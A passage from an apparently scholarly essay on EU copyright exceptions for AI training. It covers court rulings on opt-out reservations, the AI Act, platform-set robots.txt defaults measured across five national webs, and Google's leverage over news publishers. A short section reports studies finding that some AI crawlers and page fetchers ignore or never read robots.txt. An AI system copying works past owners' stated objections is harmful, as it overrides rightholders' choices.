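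Lawyers differ on how far the ruling reaches. Bird & Bird read it as confirming that the exception covers training generative models. CMS report that the court thought it irrelevant whether later training counts as mining, because matching pictures with descriptions already did. The narrower reading is safer because LAION copied the pictures to check their descriptions and did not train a generative model on them.

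Even a valid reservation would not have helped Kneschke, because the court also accepted that LAION was doing scientific research. It considered compiling the dataset applied research, even though companies could use the result. A company that trains on the pictures LAION links to cannot claim this research status. If it downloads them in the EU for commercial purposes, it must rely on Article 4 and respect any valid reservations.

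The court's reasoning about harm to owners is weaker. EU law allows copyright exceptions only if they do not unreasonably harm owners' legitimate interests, and the court counted the chance to opt out in LAION's favour. But Kneschke's agency had tried to keep bots out, and the attempt failed only because of its format. Still, the agency could have used a robots.txt file, which crawlers have been able to read since the 1990s.

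Germany's Federal Court of Justice heard Kneschke's further appeal on 3 September 2026, as Deutschlandfunk's *Fotograf klagt am Bundesgerichtshof gegen KI-Training* (2026) reported. The court is due to rule on 17 December, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026).

### Who pays while the form is unsettled

Judges elsewhere have reached different conclusions about whether a reservation in ordinary language can be valid. Open Future describes a Dutch and a Danish ruling, neither of which concerned AI training. Advocate General Szpunar's opinion in *Like Company v Google* is the most recent view.

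| Court or adviser | Date | Is a sentence in a website's terms enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Hamburg Regional Court | September 2024 | Possibly, because language models can read it |
| Amsterdam District Court | Late 2024 | Only if automated systems can detect and process it in practice |
| Danish Maritime and Commercial Court | October 2025 | It can be, if the page is publicly accessible |
| Hamburg Higher Regional Court | December 2025 | Not for copying in 2021; open for later copying |
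| Advocate General Szpunar | November 2026 | Yes, if current crawlers understand it reliably |

Owners bear most of the burden of this uncertainty. Under the Hamburg ruling, the developer generally has to prove that no reservation existed, but if there was one, the owner has to show that it was machine-readable when the copying happened. An owner therefore has to guess which form a court will accept, without knowing when a crawler will visit or what software will be common by then. She can object in every available format, but this multiplies her work.

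Developers face uncertainty too. They can skip sites with doubtful objections and lose some data, or copy them and risk a lawsuit. But an owner who objects in the wrong form automatically loses control of the work, just like one who never objects, while a developer that ignores a valid objection is held liable only if the owner finds out and sues. Kneschke waited four years after the download for the appeal court to rule that his agency had used the wrong form.

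A lawmaker could assign the task of making objections readable to whoever can do it more easily. In 2021 that was probably the website, which could add a line to its robots.txt file. Developers can now use language models to read terms of use with little effort, which favours Szpunar's answer. But even a correct reading of a clause may not show what the owner wants. The agency's terms also banned indexing, though a stock photo agency presumably wants search engines to index its pictures. LAION argued on appeal that automated systems can respect objections reliably only if everyone uses the same defined terms. Open Future agrees, and its author, Paul Keller, helps to edit a draft vocabulary at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet.

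### The AI Act and the search for a list of protocols

The EU's AI Act of 2024 added duties for companies that provide general-purpose AI models. Article 53(1)(c) requires providers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for identifying and respecting Article 4 reservations, using state-of-the-art technology where needed. Article 53(1)(d) requires providers to publish a summary of the content they used for training.

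These duties apply to any provider that places a model on the EU market and, according to a recital, it does not matter where the model was trained. This is meant to stop developers from avoiding the opt-out by training in a country with more permissive law. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the duties and can ask the Commission to approve fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If a developer training abroad ignores a photographer's objection, she can complain to the Office, but the Act does not make the foreign copying an infringement of her EU copyright.

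A voluntary Code of Practice sets out the details. In Measure 1.3, signatories commit to using crawlers that follow robots.txt and any later version that the IETF shows to be workable. They also commit to respecting other machine-readable protocols that standards bodies have adopted or an EU-level process has identified. The Commission therefore set out to agree on a list of such protocols with owners and developers.

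The European Commission has not yet secured agreement on a standard way to opt out. Its consultation, which closed in January 2026, evaluated seven protocols and revealed strong disagreement, according to *AI Opt-Out protocols Where Are We*, a summary by CEPIC, an association of picture agencies. In *Copyright & AI* (2026), published by a technology industry project, Boniface de Champris writes that participants also disagreed at a first workshop in June, after which the Commission delayed the second. In October, the licensing organisation Creative Commons still listed the lack of an agreed standard among the main problems with Article 4 in its *Key Issues* (2026).

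De Champris thinks none of the seven protocols is fit for purpose and objects most strongly to two of them. One is the TDM Reservation Protocol, which French publishers developed through a community group of the World Wide Web Consortium. The consortium has not adopted it as a standard. The other, from the Creator Assertions Working Group, relies on metadata. Websites strip metadata, and De Champris argues that it is also easy to alter and cannot reliably show who owns a work. De Champris also complains that the Commission excluded technology trade associations from the workshops, and asks the Commission to leave the matter to standards bodies such as the IETF.

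The objections to metadata are sound, but only a website's operator can edit its robots.txt file. A photographer whose pictures appear on an agency's site, in a newspaper and on a fan page may control none of those sites' robots.txt files. Metadata lets her attach an objection to the picture itself. A list that recognised only robots.txt would be easy for developers to follow, because their crawlers could read one file for a whole site, but many authors would have to rely on someone else to object for them.

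The Hamburg court reduced this problem slightly by letting Kneschke rely on his agency's reservation. Bird & Bird note that the agency's licence did not have to be exclusive. The ruling does not settle what happens when an agency's policy conflicts with the photographer's wishes, or when the website has no licence from the author.

Several large developers have meanwhile agreed on their own signal. On 30 October 2026 OpenAI announced, in *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*, that it would respect a common robots.txt entry against training. KIberblick's *Gemeinsames robots.txt-Signal gegen KI-Training* (2026), a German trade press report, says that Google and Microsoft made the same promise that day, and that an Anthropic employee had submitted the technical draft to the IETF. One entry will cover all participating companies, whereas until now websites have had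 to name each company's crawler separately and update the list whenever a new one appears. Microsoft plans to start on 1 February 2027 and Google sometime that year. OpenAI expects to start within months, and Anthropic has begun the work but given no date.

The signal should make objecting much easier for anyone who runs a website, but its terms are narrow. Under the draft, an owner who tells all crawlers to stay away has not stated a preference about training, because only the new entry counts. The draft does not cover search or the live retrieval of pages to answer a user's question. It is voluntary, and the IETF has not adopted it. In effect, developers have proposed their own altering rule. A court applying Article 4 would not have to follow it, and might well decide that an owner who bars every crawler has objected to training too.

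### Why late objections achieve little

The shared signal does not apply to data that developers have already collected. This limit matters because an objection is far more useful to the owner before training than after it.

Millions of works change the same weights during training, so the finished model has no separate entry for a given drawing that an engineer could delete. Removing the drawing from the dataset after training does not change the weights. Retraining the model without the drawing would remove its influence, but the developer would have to repeat the whole run. Researchers have developed "unlearning" methods that try to avoid this, though it is hard to verify that they remove every trace. A developer that has released the weights publicly cannot recall the copies others have downloaded.

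The law offers little help to an owner who objects after a work has been copied. Under the Hamburg court's approach, whether copying is lawful depends on the circumstances at the time, so a later objection does not make it unlawful. Other people may also hold copies in datasets they collected before the owner objected.

A late objection may still affect the next model. Developers replace their models often, and each training run makes new copies of the dataset. An owner could argue that the developer must satisfy Article 4 again before each run. A developer could reply that Article 4 lets it keep its copies for as long as mining requires. No EU court has settled this, so it is unclear whether developers must check their stored data for new objections.

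Mistakes are therefore harder to undo when training is allowed by default. An owner who refuses training can grant a licence the next day if she changes her mind, but one who fails to object cannot get her work out of the existing model. This matters because, as Adler pointed out about contract losses, people often do not know in advance how much they stand to lose.

Suppose a work is worth £5 to a developer, and training on it has a 90% chance of costing the owner £1 and a 10% chance of costing her £20. Her expected loss is £2.90, so training now produces an average gain of £2.10. If everyone waited until the loss was known, the developer could use the work only when the loss was £1, for an average gain of £3.60. Waiting is therefore better by £1.50, unless the delay would cost the developer more than that per work. An owner can preserve the choice by objecting now and licensing later, but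 she will do so only if objecting costs her less than the loss she expects.

### The Szpunar opinion

*Like Company v Google* is the first case in which the Court of Justice can interpret Article 4 for generative AI. Like Company runs news websites in Hungary. It claims that Google used its articles to train the models behind the Gemini chatbot, and that Gemini reproduced the articles in answers to users in 2023 and 2024. A Budapest court referred four questions to the Court of Justice, two of them about training.

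In his opinion of 3 November 2026, Szpunar advised the Court not to answer the training questions. His reasons were that nothing showed Google had trained on Like Company's articles, and that training is not an "online use" of a press publication, which is what the EU's special right for press publishers covers. He still discussed training for completeness, and concluded that Article 4 generally permits it. He warned at the start of the opinion that some of his views on hypothetical matters are provisional.

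He made this conclusion subject to the two conditions of Article 4. As KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026) summarises them, developers may not take works from obviously illegal sources, such as pirate libraries, or bypass technical protection. They must also respect objections. Suitable ways to object include robots.txt and Google-Extended, Google's control for websites that do not want their content used to train Gemini.

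Szpunar also considered whether publishers who leave their websites open implicitly consent to a chatbot retrieving their articles to answer a question. He concluded that they do not, and that such answers can infringe the publishers' right if they follow an article's wording so closely that users no longer need the original. For training, the developer does not need to show consent, because the exception applies without it. An owner who has not objected to training has left the default in place, but she has not agreed to other uses of her work. If a legislature later required developers to pay silent owners, it would not be overriding a bargain between them.

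The Court's judges have begun to deliberate but have not ruled, and KIberblick reported no date for the judgment. If they follow Szpunar's advice on admissibility, they will not issue a binding ruling on training, and national courts will have only his provisional view. Two more Hungarian cases on generative AI and copyright are pending, according to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *First Reflections on AG Szpunar's Opinion in Like Company* (2026), so the Court may have to return to the subject.

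Like Company faced the usual difficulty that the developer holds the records of what it copied. Szpunar pointed to the training summaries under the AI Act as a way to check whether developers respect objections. The Commission describes their contents in its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright*, a reply to a resolution of March 2026. Providers must name their crawlers, say when they collected the data and list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped. Small and medium-sized companies must list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower.

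A large publisher may learn from such a summary that a developer collected pages from its site. An illustrator with a small website will probably not find it listed. If her drawings are on a large platform, she may find the platform listed but still not know whether the developer used them. The Commission recommends that developers answer owners' questions about particular domains, but they do not have to.

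### A presumption of use

On 10 March 2026, the European Parliament proposed a remedy in a resolution that also called for fair remuneration. A developer that does not disclose what it trained on would be presumed to have used a work unless it showed that it had not. The resolution has no legal force, since only the Commission can normally propose EU legislation.

The presumption would work as a penalty default on the developer, which could avoid an unwelcome assumption by disclosing what it copied. Schwartz and Scott would not use the term here, because there is no contract for the disclosure to improve, but the developer would have the same incentive to disclose as a miller with an unusual loss has under *Hadley*.

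LAION's experience shows why such an incentive is necessary. It published a list of 5.85 billion links, so a photographer could look for his own pictures, and it has since had to defend itself in three courts. A developer that publishes nothing is much harder to sue. As long as disclosure makes lawsuits more likely, a well-advised company will disclose as little as the law allows.

The effect of a presumption depends on how often owners sue. For a developer that stays silent, the expected cost of using one work without a necessary licence is

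*q* × *s* × *A*

where *q* is the chance that the owner sues, *s* is the chance that she can establish use, and *A* is the award. Take the earlier figures of £4 for a licence and £40 for an award, and suppose that one owner in five sues. If only 10% of those who sue can prove use, silence costs the developer £0.80 per work, and it has no financial reason to buy a licence. If a presumption raises the success rate to 90%, silence costs £7.20, and the licence is cheaper. But if only one owner in twenty sues, silence costs £1.80 even with the presumption. It would therefore do most for large publishers and organisations that can sue over many works at once.

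The presumption that a work was used would also not establish that the use was unlawful. Under Article 4, training on a work is lawful unless the owner has validly objected or the developer lacked lawful access. An owner who benefits from the presumption would still need an objection in a valid form, the point on which Kneschke lost. An owner who never objected would normally receive no compensation, even with proof of use, unless the EU also introduced a right to payment.

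Developers object to the cost. Biga treats both a rebuttable presumption and a duty to license every item as major barriers to data access. Grouping them overstates the presumption's burden, because a developer that discloses properly never faces the presumption and does not need a licence for works whose owners have not objected. The objection has more force if the law demands more detail than developers can provide. A company can easily log web addresses while it crawls, but it may be unable to reconstruct the sources of a dataset it bought or collected years ago. It would then have to prove without records that it did not use a work. This risk would fall mostly on small developers that rely on other people's datasets. A legislature could reduce it by applying the presumption only to data collected after the law takes effect and by stating exactly which records are enough.

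### The Commission's reply and the copyright review

In its reply to Parliament, the Commission does not mention the presumption. It promises to explore whether owners need more help getting information and to look into ways to strengthen their position when they enforce their rights. It refers Parliament to the Court of Justice on the meaning of a reservation. It is also preparing a review of the 2019 directive, including the effects of both mining exceptions.

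The Commission then announced another consultation on 29 September, in *La Commission sollicite un retour d'information sur les défis* (2026). It asked owners, AI companies, research organisations and others about the use of copyright works in AI, online piracy, payments to performers and copyright in research. It closed on 3 November, the day of Szpunar's opinion. So far the Commission has kept the 2019 default and left its hardest question to judges, as Schwartz and Scott's account of lawmakers under pressure from opposing lobbies would predict. The review could still change this.

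The Commission is finalising a study of a registry where owners could record their objections. The registry would change the altering rule but not the default. Software would compute a digital fingerprint from each work's content, and developers could compare the fingerprints with the files in their datasets. Creative Commons asked for an EU registry in its October submission. International copyright treaties restrict making registration a condition of protection, so the Commission describes the registry as an additional way to object.

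If the matching worked, a single objection could cover every copy of an illustrator's drawing, including copies on websites she does not control and files that have lost their metadata. Developers could also check data they had already collected before a new training run. Small changes to an image might defeat the matching, and someone would have to stop people from registering works they do not own. Without a registry, an author whose work appears on other people's websites depends largely on those sites' operators to object.

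## Who sets the opt-outs: a measurement of five national webs

Many of those operators do not write their own robots.txt files. A merchant who rents an online shop from an e-commerce platform gets the file with the shop, and the platform may already have added an objection to AI training. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) measures how often this happens in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany. Lawenda uses the term "delegated consent" for a consent signal that a platform sets on behalf of its users.

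### Tracing each signal to its source

Lawenda took the domains that Common Crawl had recorded in the five national zones (.pl, .cz, .sk, .hu and .de) and tried to visit every one in October 2026. 3,445,751 sites responded. Software checked each site's robots.txt file, the metadata of its home page and the separate files that newer protocols use.

In every country, more than 93% of the opt-outs were one of two kinds of robots.txt entry. One kind bars a named AI crawler, such as OpenAI's GPTBot, from the whole site. The other uses Content Signals, a format that the network company Cloudflare introduced in 2025. A line such as "search=yes, ai-train=no" allows the site to be used for search but not for AI training. The TDM Reservation Protocol (TDMRep) accounted for at most 1.73% of opt-outs in any country. Objections in a website's terms, like the one Kneschke's agency relied on, appeared on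 fewer than one site in a thousand.

To find out who had written each opt-out, Lawenda compared the files with each other and with known templates. A platform generates its customers' files automatically, so the same text appears on thousands of sites. Lawenda classed an opt-out as a platform default if the template includes it unless the customer removes it, and as a platform option if the customer has to switch it on. Identical files that matched no template probably came from a plugin or a copied list. Lawenda counted the rest as individual files, but 43% of these also looked machine-generated, so owners wrote fewer opt-outs than the category suggests.

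### Defaults and switches

Only 45,837 sites, or 1.3%, opted out. The rate ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. Defaults set by platforms and hosting companies produced 78% of the Czech opt-outs and 71% of the Slovak ones, but only 15% to 20% in the other three countries.

| Service | Starting position | Share of its sites that opt out |
|---|---|---|
| IdoSell, Polish online shops | AI crawlers blocked | 95.2% |
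| Shoptet, online shops | Training refused, search allowed | 60.3% (Czech), 62.4% (Slovak), 67.0% (Hungarian) |
| Cloudflare's managed robots.txt | Off until the customer turns it on | 0.32% to 2.09%, depending on the country |
| Squarespace, a website builder | Off until the customer turns it on | 0.19% |

Shoptet's merchants did not set their opt-outs themselves. Lawenda checked archived copies of 25 shops' files and found that the line had appeared in 23 of them between mid-August and mid-September 2026, which points to a single software release. When Lawenda opened a trial shop in November, the option to refuse training was already selected.

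More than a third of Shoptet's shops have no such line. Their merchants may have removed it, or Shoptet may never have applied the default to them. The second explanation is more likely, since so few customers of the other services change the default.

These figures support the prediction that defaults are sticky. The opt-out rates at IdoSell and Squarespace are 95 percentage points apart, but they would be similar if both services' customers had the same wishes and acted on them. If 30% of each group wanted to opt out, at least 65% of IdoSell's customers would have a setting they did not want, as would nearly 30% of Squarespace's. Whatever percentage we assume for both groups, these two figures would add up to at least 95.

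The calculation has two weaknesses. Polish shopkeepers may not want the same things as Squarespace's customers, and many owners on both services may have no view at all. Someone who keeps a setting she doesn't care about is not an example of a sticky default in the contract scholars' sense, because no other rule would suit her better. Lawenda measured settings but did not ask owners what they wanted.

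### Why Czech and Slovak sites opt out more often

Shoptet serves both the Czech and the Slovak market. Without its template, the Czech opt-out rate would fall from 3.82% to 0.84% and the Slovak rate from 2.94% to 0.88%, close to Germany's 0.70%. The pattern of opt-outs is nearly the same in the two countries, even though the Czech statute requires machine-readable means for online works and the Slovak statute doesn't prescribe a form.

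Lawenda tested this with a statistical model that estimates how a site's country and platform each relate to its chance of opting out. Based on country alone, a Czech site was 3.24 percentage points more likely to opt out than a German one. Adding platform to the model reduced the gap to 0.33 points. Platforms therefore account for about 90% of the Czech difference from Germany and 84% of the Slovak one, but much less of the Polish one.

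The model does not prove that the platforms caused the difference. Lawenda identified Shoptet shops from the same file that carries the opt-out, so a merchant who replaced the whole file no longer counted as a Shoptet customer. This probably exaggerates the platform's effect. Lawenda also formed the hypotheses after first looking at the data, and five countries are too few to separate the effect of national law from their other differences. The timing of Shoptet's release is better evidence of cause than the model, because the line appeared on existing shops within a few weeks.

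### What Common Crawl's lists leave out

Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, obeys robots.txt, so a site that blocks it rarely gets onto Common Crawl's lists. A study based on those lists will therefore miss some of the owners who object most clearly. To measure the gap, Lawenda drew a random sample of 10,000 domains from the Slovak registry, which publishes all 493,505 of its domain names. In this sample, 4.30% of the reachable sites opted out, compared with 2.94% on the list, so the list misses about a third of Slovak opt-outs.

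In the sample, platform defaults produced 30% of the opt-outs, not 71%, and individual files produced 47%. One reason for the difference is that Cloudflare's managed file blocks CCBot, and 46 of the 47 sampled sites that used it were missing from Common Crawl's list. One platform therefore produces most of the opt-outs in the Slovak web as Common Crawl records it, but not in the Slovak web as a whole. The Czech figure of 78% is probably too high for the same reason, but the Czech registry does not publish a list to check it against.

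The figures from the lists still matter for training because many developers use Common Crawl's data. Sites that block CCBot are already mostly absent from that data. Among the remaining sites, a platform's default is often the only objection a developer will find.

### Popular sites and ordinary ones

About 1% of the sites in each country appear in Tranco, a ranking of the world's most popular websites. These sites opted out 3.6 to 13 times as often as the rest. Of the 131 German sites in the global top 10,000, 31.3% opted out.

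Earlier studies mostly counted popular sites or sites in training datasets, so their figures look much higher than Lawenda's. In 2024 Longpre and colleagues found restrictive rules on 26.5% of the 2,000 largest domains in three training datasets, but on only 3.4% of a random sample from the same datasets. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) found that 64.1% of the robots.txt files it collected contained only general rules for all crawlers.

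The gap fits the prediction that objections come mainly from owners who can protect many works at once. A newspaper can cover a million articles with one file. Lawenda's count treats that newspaper the same as a hairdresser's home page, so the share of works under an opt-out could be far higher than 1.3%. Popular sites may also object more often because their content is worth more to developers, or because their owners have followed the public debate. Lawenda's data cannot separate these reasons from a difference in resources.

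### What silence means

A site without an opt-out may belong to someone who doesn't mind training, has never heard of robots.txt, wants AI systems to know about the site, or finds objecting too much trouble. The right policy depends on how common each of these reasons is, which can't be determined from the robots.txt files.

Many owners of small sites may not care whether their pages are used for training. A plumber whose page lists an address and prices has little to lose from it. Owners may also not know how to opt out. *Putting GenAI on Notice* (2025), a legal analysis of scraping, argues that large companies may have staff to maintain the file, but most owners probably don't know what it is or how to use it.

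The wish to stay visible probably matters most for businesses. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) surveyed 569 startup websites in October 2026 and found that 467 named no AI crawler and only three blocked a crawler used for AI search. Startups usually have someone who can edit a text file, so ignorance is a weaker explanation for their silence. But most of these sites had not expressly welcomed AI crawlers either, and a silent file doesn't show whether the founder wants visibility or never thought about it. In *Your site, your rules*, a Cloudflare blog post of July 2026, Lee and Becker call the choice facing small sites a "Faustian bargain" because some companies use a single crawler for both search and training. An owner who fears losing search traffic may stay silent even though she objects to training.

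The effort of opting out is easier to document. *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, a page by the news industry standards body IPTC, recommends thirteen techniques to publishers who want to opt out. Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues (2026), in *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in*, add that nobody can opt out every copy of a work online, and that individual creators find it especially hard to keep up as the technology changes. Cloudflare said in July 2025 that it wrote a managed file because many sites lacked the time to create or maintain their own.

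Some evidence suggests that more owners object when objecting is easier. Rijo (2026) reports in *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training* that 17% of the sites on Cloudflare's network block AI training, while under 1% block search. Blocking takes one setting in Cloudflare's control panel, and since July 2025 the company has asked new customers about it when they add a domain. If silent owners were all indifferent, making the choice easier would not change how many object. But the 17% is not directly comparable with Lawenda's figures of 2.1% or less for the managed file, because it covers Cloudflare's customers everywhere and includes blocks on the network itself, which do not appear in robots.txt.

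### Whether crawlers obey

An objection protects a work only if crawlers obey it, and Lawenda did not test this. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, set up websites and recorded which crawlers visited them. Seven large crawlers, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl, obeyed robots.txt. Bytespider, the crawler of TikTok's owner ByteDance, read the file and ignored it. Of 23 crawlers that fetch pages for smaller AI assistants, 20 never requested the file.

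More recent evidence mostly concerns software that fetches a page to answer a user's question. PPC Land reported in 2026 that TollBit, a company that sells publishers tools for managing AI crawlers, found that 15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached addresses that robots.txt disallowed. OpenAI and Perplexity both state that robots.txt may not apply when a user triggers the visit, whereas Anthropic states that all its bots obey the file. This evidence doesn't show that developers ignore objections to training, which is harder to check because a website's logs record who fetched a page but not what the company did with it. Robots.txt also has no effect on a developer that gets the page from someone else's copy.

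The format of the opt-out matters. IdoSell's file names individual crawlers, and the large crawlers obeyed that kind of rule in the 2024 test. Shoptet's default writes only a Content Signals line, and *Content Signals*, a guide from the software vendor Lumar, noted in July 2026 that no crawler had committed to following that format. Most Czech opt-outs may therefore have little practical effect at present, even if a court would accept them as valid reservations. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft have promised to respect a shared signal, and under its draft only the new entry will count. Shoptet could add that entry to all its shops in one release, but owners who wrote their own files would first have to hear about the change.

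Some sites refuse AI crawlers without announcing it. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) reports that 32% of the sites tested turned away at least one visitor that identified itself as an AI bot, although only 13% disallowed training crawlers in robots.txt. For AI page fetchers, 88% of refusals came from sites whose robots.txt did not disallow them. Unlike a request in robots.txt, a network block stops the copying, but a developer who finds the same work elsewhere has no sign that the owner objects.

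### Whose decision is a platform's default?

Article 4 requires the rightholder to reserve the right expressly. On a Shoptet site, the platform writes the opt-out line, the merchant runs the shop, and a manufacturer or photographer may own the product pictures. Lawenda considers it legally open whether the platform's default counts as the rightholder's decision.

The Hamburg appeal court let Kneschke rely on his agency's reservation, treating the agency as a licensee acting within a contract. A court could extend this to a platform whose terms of service authorise it to manage a customer's robots.txt file. But the agency had chosen its own terms to protect the pictures it sold, while a merchant who has never seen Shoptet's setting has not expressed any choice about training. By the same argument that an illustrator who stays silent has not agreed to training, a merchant who leaves the platform's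 default alone has not objected to training.

A rule that disregarded platform defaults would be difficult to apply, because the line in the file is the same whether the merchant ignored the setting or read it and agreed with it. If developers could ignore all such lines, the merchants who agreed would have to object again in some other way. This is a good reason to treat the default as valid, at least where the platform has told its customers about it.

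But developers can reasonably complain that if default settings count as opt-outs, one company's product decision can remove thousands of sites from training without any owner asking for it. Lawenda notes that this could reduce the material available in smaller languages such as Czech, Slovak and Hungarian. Developers also have a precedent for refusing to comply. In 2012 Microsoft turned on Do Not Track, a browser signal against online tracking, by default in Internet Explorer 10. The main American advertising alliance responded that its members did not have to honour a signal that the browser's maker had set.

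Defaults can also favour developers. Springnest's *Choosing how AI tools may use your content*, a help page from a website platform, explains that permission for AI training is ticked by default for every existing and new site. In the EU this changes little, since silence already permits training. In a country where developers need permission, a developer might claim that a published "yes" is a licence. A court should be slower to accept a default "yes" than a default "no", because a platform cannot license works without the right to do so, and an owner who never saw the box would lose control of her work.

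### Three ways to design the setting

Lawenda compares three designs. A platform can opt its customers out and tell them so, ask them to choose when they sign up, or set no opt-out and leave the decision to them.

**A default with disclosure** protects the most sites, as IdoSell and Shoptet show, but nobody knows how many owners want it. In *Say it once*, a Cloudflare post of August 2026, Lee points out that a shop may want AI developers to crawl and train on everything, so that a chatbot recommends its sofas. If that is right, IdoSell and Shoptet have opted out owners who have an unusual amount to gain from training. Shoptet limits the possible harm by allowing search and taking no position on AI answers, while an IdoSell merchant has to change a setting before robots.txt allows AI robots.

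If a platform asks about AI training at sign-up, a court can more easily attribute the decision to the owner. The question reaches only new customers unless the platform also asks existing ones, and its wording can steer the answer. Lawenda cites field studies of cookie notices in which a preselected option, or just the position of the notice, changed how people responded.

Cloudflare has tried a mixture of the two. In July 2026 it announced that it would block training crawlers by default on pages with ads, for all new domains. In August it changed the plan so that new customers can state that they earn money from ads on their site, which sets training to "disallow". Everyone else starts without a block. Owners know whether they earn money from ads, so they can answer without understanding AI training. Separate defaults for two groups with different interests avoid some of the error of a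 single rule for everyone.

Setting no default leaves owners free to choose, but at most 2.1% of customers used the switches that Lawenda measured. In the EU, the law's own default then applies, so setting none isn't neutral.

Owners can reverse a mistaken refusal more easily than a mistaken permission, which matters most to those with much to lose from training. A platform that hosts artists' portfolios therefore has a stronger case for opting its customers out by default than a platform that hosts shops. Asking shop owners at sign-up would do less harm to those who want the exposure than opting them out.

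## Google's crawler and the press: what it costs to opt out

News publishers, like other website owners who fear losing search traffic, find it hard to object to AI use of their pages, especially by Google. Google's crawler, Googlebot, collects pages for the search engine, and Google also uses those pages in its AI products. A publisher that blocks Googlebot to keep its articles out of the AI products may also disappear from search results. The right to refuse is therefore less useful to publishers that rely heavily on search traffic.

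### A newspaper and a search company

Suppose a search company uses a newspaper's articles to write AI answers. The use is worth £100,000 a year to the company and costs the newspaper £40,000, because some readers no longer visit its site. The law allows the use unless the newspaper objects. Whether the company pays a fee depends on each side's outside option, which is what it would have without a deal.

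If objecting costs nothing, the newspaper will object whenever talks fail. It then loses nothing and the company gains nothing. The newspaper will accept any fee above £40,000 and the company will pay up to £100,000, so if they split the difference the fee is £70,000.

Suppose instead that objecting costs the newspaper £20,000 in search traffic. Its outside option is now a loss of £20,000, so it will accept any fee above £20,000, and splitting the difference gives a fee of £60,000. If objecting costs £50,000, the newspaper is better off accepting the £40,000 loss. The company knows the newspaper will not object, so it pays nothing.

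| Search traffic lost by objecting | What the newspaper does without a deal | Fee | Effect on newspaper | Effect on company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £0 | Objects | £70,000 | +£30,000 | +£30,000 |
| £20,000 | Objects | £60,000 | +£20,000 | +£40,000 |
| £50,000 | Stays silent | £0 | −£40,000 | +£100,000 |

The company uses the articles in all three cases and the combined gain is always £60,000, but the division of that gain changes. The fee drops from about £50,000 to zero once objecting costs more than the harm it prevents.

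Opt-in would not solve this by itself. If the company needed permission but could remove any newspaper that refused from its search results, a newspaper with £50,000 of search traffic at stake would give permission for free. Something similar happened in France in 2019, when a new law let press publishers refuse or charge for online use of their articles. Google announced that it would show extracts only from publishers that licensed them for free, and most agreed. This case fits Ben-Shahar's warning that a strong party will contract out of a default set against it.

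The £100,000 figure also holds only if the company cannot easily replace the newspaper's articles. If rival papers cover the same events, losing one paper may cost the company only £10,000. That is less than the newspaper would need, so there is no deal. A newspaper that can object freely then keeps its readers but earns no fee. A company that lost every newspaper at once would have much more reason to pay.

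### The Advocate General's premise

Szpunar's opinion in *Like Company v Google* was more optimistic about publishers' position. On his reading of EU law, they can block chatbots by technical means and sue over answers that follow an article too closely. He writes in point 235 that this leaves them in "a strong bargaining position", because chatbots need press articles to answer questions about the news accurately. Yet when he rejects Google's argument about implied consent in point 227, he notes that Google uses the same bots for search and for its chatbot, so blocking them may affect how a site appears in search.

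In *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, the competition scholar Schrepel (2026) argues that the fact in point 227 undermines the conclusion in point 235. A publisher that blocks Google risks losing most of its readers, while a chatbot provider that loses one publisher can use another. Szpunar never states what either side would have without a deal.

Schrepel also audited the opinion's other claims about the market. Of its 239 points, 34 state a premise about matters such as prices, licensing, traffic or bargaining. A second reader listed these premises without seeing the first list, and Schrepel reconciled the two. Eighteen of the premises cite no source, and the other 16 rest on material such as legal scholarship, US rulings, press reports and company blog posts. Only one cites a figure, a marketing website's statistic on searches that end without a click, which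 Szpunar notes Google disputes. None cites a competition authority, although five such authorities have examined dealings between Google and press publishers since 2020.

The number of unsourced premises proves little by itself. Schrepel accepts that an unsourced premise can be true and that several of these are standard, such as the premise that a tariff may work better than individual licences when transaction costs are high. Szpunar was also answering questions about copyright and publishers' rights, not market power. The premise about bargaining deserves more scrutiny than the rest because Szpunar's claim to have balanced the interests of publishers and chatbot providers depends on it.

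His reasoning does hold for some chatbots. A model cannot answer a question about this morning's news from last year's training data, so it has to fetch an article. A provider without a search engine has little leverage over publishers, because they lose few readers by blocking its crawler. Even Google has let publishers keep articles out of Gemini without leaving search since it launched Google-Extended on 28 September 2023. According to Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, Like Company's claim covers June 2023 to May 2024, so this option existed for most of that time.

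Schrepel's criticism is stronger for AI Overviews (the summaries above Google's search results) and AI Mode (its conversational search), because Google-Extended did not keep articles out of these answers. Szpunar also generalizes too quickly from the press as a whole to individual publishers. Chatbots need news articles, but seldom those of one particular newspaper.

### Training and live retrieval

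Szpunar's claim about bargaining concerns the live retrieval of articles for answers, often called grounding. A publisher that blocks retrieval makes future answers worse, so threatening to refuse continues to give it leverage. With training, the publisher loses most of that leverage once the developer has copied its archive.

An opt-out may cover one use and not another. *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), a decision by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, describes which uses each of Google's controls covers.

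| What Google does with an article | How a publisher can refuse |
|---|---|
| Trains models for use outside search | Google-Extended |
| Retrieves it for answers outside search, as in Gemini | Google-Extended |
| Trains or fine-tunes models for AI features in search | Google-Extended, which Google told the CMA it could apply to fine-tuning |
| Retrieves it for AI Overviews and AI Mode | A separate opt-out, available since June 2026 |

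Many publishers asked the CMA for separate controls over training and retrieval. Google replied that publishers could then free-ride by accepting retrieval, which brings them visitors, while refusing the training that makes AI products possible. The CMA did not require Google to split Google-Extended, so a publisher that uses it to refuse training also gives up any visitors that links in Gemini's answers would have brought. Google has a point about free-riding, but it could deal with the problem by paying publishers for training, instead of keeping a combined control that gives them more to lose by refusing.

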